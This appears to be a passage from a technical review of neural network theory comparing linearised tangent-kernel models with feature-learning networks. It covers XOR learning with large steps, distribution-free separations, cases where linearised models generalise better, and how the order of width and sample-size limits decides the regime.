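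Adding more neurons does not always help, either. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proved that even a model with exponentially many random features in d cannot approximate some single ReLU neurons unless its coefficients are also exponentially large. Which neuron the model fails to approximate can depend on its random features, whereas the polynomial limits hold for any fixed target.

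### Large steps on the XOR problem

Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, proved that a network can learn XOR quickly if it leaves the linear regime. Each input has d coordinates of ±1, and the label is y = x₁x₂. The network is

f(x;w) = (1/(2m)) Σ_i a_i (w_i·x)²,

where half of the fixed output weights a_i are +1 and half are −1. Training minimises the linear loss −y·f(x;w), using a fresh batch of examples at each step. With batches of at least d·log¹⁴d examples and a step size of m, the test accuracy after log d steps tends to 100% as d grows. The width m can stay constant. By comparison, the results that Taheri and colleagues list for the linear regime need a width polynomial in d and about d² examples and steps.

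The theorem's constants are impractical. For d = 100, the factor log¹⁴d is about two billion, even with natural logarithms. The failure probability also includes a term e^{−m/16}, which is 29% for m = 20. Real training needs far less than the theorem requires. Taheri and colleagues brought the test error below 1% with m = 20, a step size of 20 and batches of only 3d examples, and the number of steps this took grew logarithmically with d.

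To see why so few steps are enough, suppose the batches are so large that averages over them are exact. The average of y·xxᵀ is a matrix M that swaps the first two coordinates of a vector and sets the rest to zero. One step then changes w_i to w_i + a_iMw_i. If a_i = 1, this doubles the part of w_i along (1, 1, 0, …, 0), removes the part along (1, −1, 0, …, 0), and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. If a_i = −1, it removes the first part and doubles the second.

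The growing part starts at a size of about 1/√d and reaches about √d after log₂ d steps. The other coordinates together still contribute only about 1 to w_i·x. Apart from positive factors, the output is then close to (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂, which has the same sign as the label.

The linearised model keeps using the initial weights. If it trains with the same loss and unlimited data, its output approaches a multiple of x₁x₂ plus an unwanted quadratic term that is typically √(d/(2m)) times as large. This calculation is not in the paper. For d = 100 and m = 20, the unwanted term is about 1.6 times as large as the useful one, so the model classifies only about three quarters of inputs correctly. It needs a width well above d to do much better.

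The central assumption of the gap bounds, that the gradients stay close to their initial values, fails here. The gradient with respect to w_i is a_i(w_i·x)x/m, and w_i·x grows from order 1 to order √d during training, so the tangent kernel grows by a factor of order d. The step size also violates the small-step condition in Taheri and colleagues' own theorem for nearly linear training. But small steps alone would not keep the network in the linear regime, because with exact averages, gradient flow for a time of m·ln d produces the same growth in the weights. The large steps mainly reduce the number of updates.

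### A separation for every input distribution

The theorems above assume a particular input distribution, so the advantage of learned features might depend on that choice. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that this advantage can hold for every distribution. The inputs consist of k blocks of k² binary variables. Each block has its own condition requiring certain variables in that block to have given values, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition.

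Barzilai trains a two-layer ReLU network with one noisy gradient-sign step on the hidden layer, followed by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the output layer. For any fixed target error, the training time is at most exponential in k^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Any fixed set of features that can represent all the target functions linearly must be exponentially large in k. A linearised network is a linear predictor on fixed features, with its initial output as one extra feature, so this lower bound applies to it whatever its architecture.

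The comparison somewhat favours the network. It has a separate group of neurons for each block, so its design already uses part of the problem's structure. The fixed features must also represent every function exactly, while the network is allowed a small share of errors.

### Tasks where the linearised model does as well or better

For some targets, no network can beat the linearised model on average. One example is the target function ∇f(x;θ₀)·v, where v is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Its values at the training inputs and a test input are jointly normal, with covariances given by the initial tangent kernel. The conditional mean, which minimises expected squared error, is therefore k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁻¹y. A fully trained linearised model with zero initial output makes exactly this prediction. The target is already linear in the initial features, so learning new ones can only add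 error on average.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of an eigenfunction of a network's initial tangent kernel, then trained both the network and its linearised model on these labels. The linearised models had much higher validation accuracy than the networks. Eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues were harder for both kinds of model to learn, so the linearised model still predicted which tasks would be difficult for the network.

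To find out why the networks did worse, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared three models on the 400th eigenfunction: a ResNet18, its linearisation at initialisation, and a linear model that used the trained ResNet18's gradients. The first and third fitted the training labels much faster than the linearisation at initialisation, but their test accuracy was much lower. Training had aligned the tangent kernel with the training labels, which made them easier to fit but worsened predictions on new images. Changes in the kernel can also help on other tasks. Fort and colleagues had found that a few epochs of training greatly improved the linearised model on the usual CIFAR labels.

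The difference in accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Some networks were much more accurate than their linearised models, but mostly on larger training sets. On small training sets, the parameters moved less and the accuracies were similar. The large differences on CIFAR-10 in an earlier section came from training on the full training set, so they do not imply that the linearised model would do badly with a few hundred images.

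In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) derived a condition under which learned features help in networks with several layers but no nonlinear activation. They compare ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on a hidden layer's features after a single gradient step with ridge regression on the initial features. At infinite width, the initial features give the same kernel as the raw inputs. The network's tangent kernel is also proportional to the input kernel, so ridge regression on the initial features is equivalent to a linearised model with a penalty and zero initial output.

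The step adds one new component to the kernel, in a direction that depends on the training targets. The new predictor is the old one multiplied by a single number c ≥ 1. Ridge regression shrinks predictions towards zero, and multiplying by c partly reverses this. That reduces the error from too much shrinkage but amplifies noise. Without a ridge penalty, c = 1 and the predictor does not change.

Whether this helps depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin draw inputs with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + γ. The target is a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and ρ measures how strongly it depends on the special direction. If there are ψ < 1 training examples per input dimension, then for a range of settings the learned features beat even the best ridge regression on the initial ones if

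(1 + γψ)²/(γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³/(γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³).

For ψ = 0.2 and γ = 10, this condition holds when the signal-to-noise ratio ρ²/σ² is between about 0.13 and 0.48. The condition is sufficient, so learned features may also help outside this range. But if no direction stands out (γ = 0), or the target does not depend on the one that does (ρ = 0), learned features cannot beat the best ridge regression on the initial features, whatever the step size or penalty. These results cover one training step of a network that is linear in its inputs, so the exact thresholds may not hold for ordinary networks.

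### The order of limits

The separations are compatible with the gap theorems because different quantities grow in the two kinds of result. In the main theorems for wide networks, the dataset is fixed and the width grows, with the output scaled by 1/√m. For the sample-size limits, Ghorbani and colleagues first take the width to infinity, then increase the number of examples and the dimension. A network that is wide enough for its dataset therefore has the same polynomial limits as its linearised model, even though all its weights are trained.

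| What grows | What happens |
|---|---|
| Width, with output scaling 1/√m and fixed data and training time | The prediction gap goes to zero |
| Width first, then the dimension and sample size | The network has the same polynomial limits as the kernel |
| Width, with output scaling 1/m and training time proportional to m | The features can keep changing at any width |
| Dimension and sample size, with constant width | The network can learn features, as on XOR |
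| Sample size, with infinite width and fixed dimension | The kernel can learn polynomials of higher and higher degree |

Infinite width alone therefore does not determine which regime applies. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes the regime to the relationship between the initial scale, the learning rate and the width. The third row of the table describes the mean-field limit. In *Deep Learning*, Bartlett and colleagues note that this limit corresponds to a smaller and perhaps more realistic initialisation, and that training behaves in an essentially different way there.

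The transfer rule from the previous section also works in reverse, so a difference in test error gives a lower bound on the prediction gap. In the single-neuron example with 1,000 training points, the kernel predictor has an RMS error of about 0.30 relative to the target. If a network's RMS error is at most 0.10, its predictions must differ from the kernel predictor's by an RMS distance of at least about 0.20. The same bound applies to the gap between the network and its linearised model if the linearised model has the same error as the kernel predictor.

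The gap theorems do not rule out a difference of this size at ordinary widths. For 1,000 examples with labels of ±1, the explicit bound for two-layer tanh networks falls below 0.20 only at widths above about 9 × 10¹², even if σ_min² has its largest possible value of 1.
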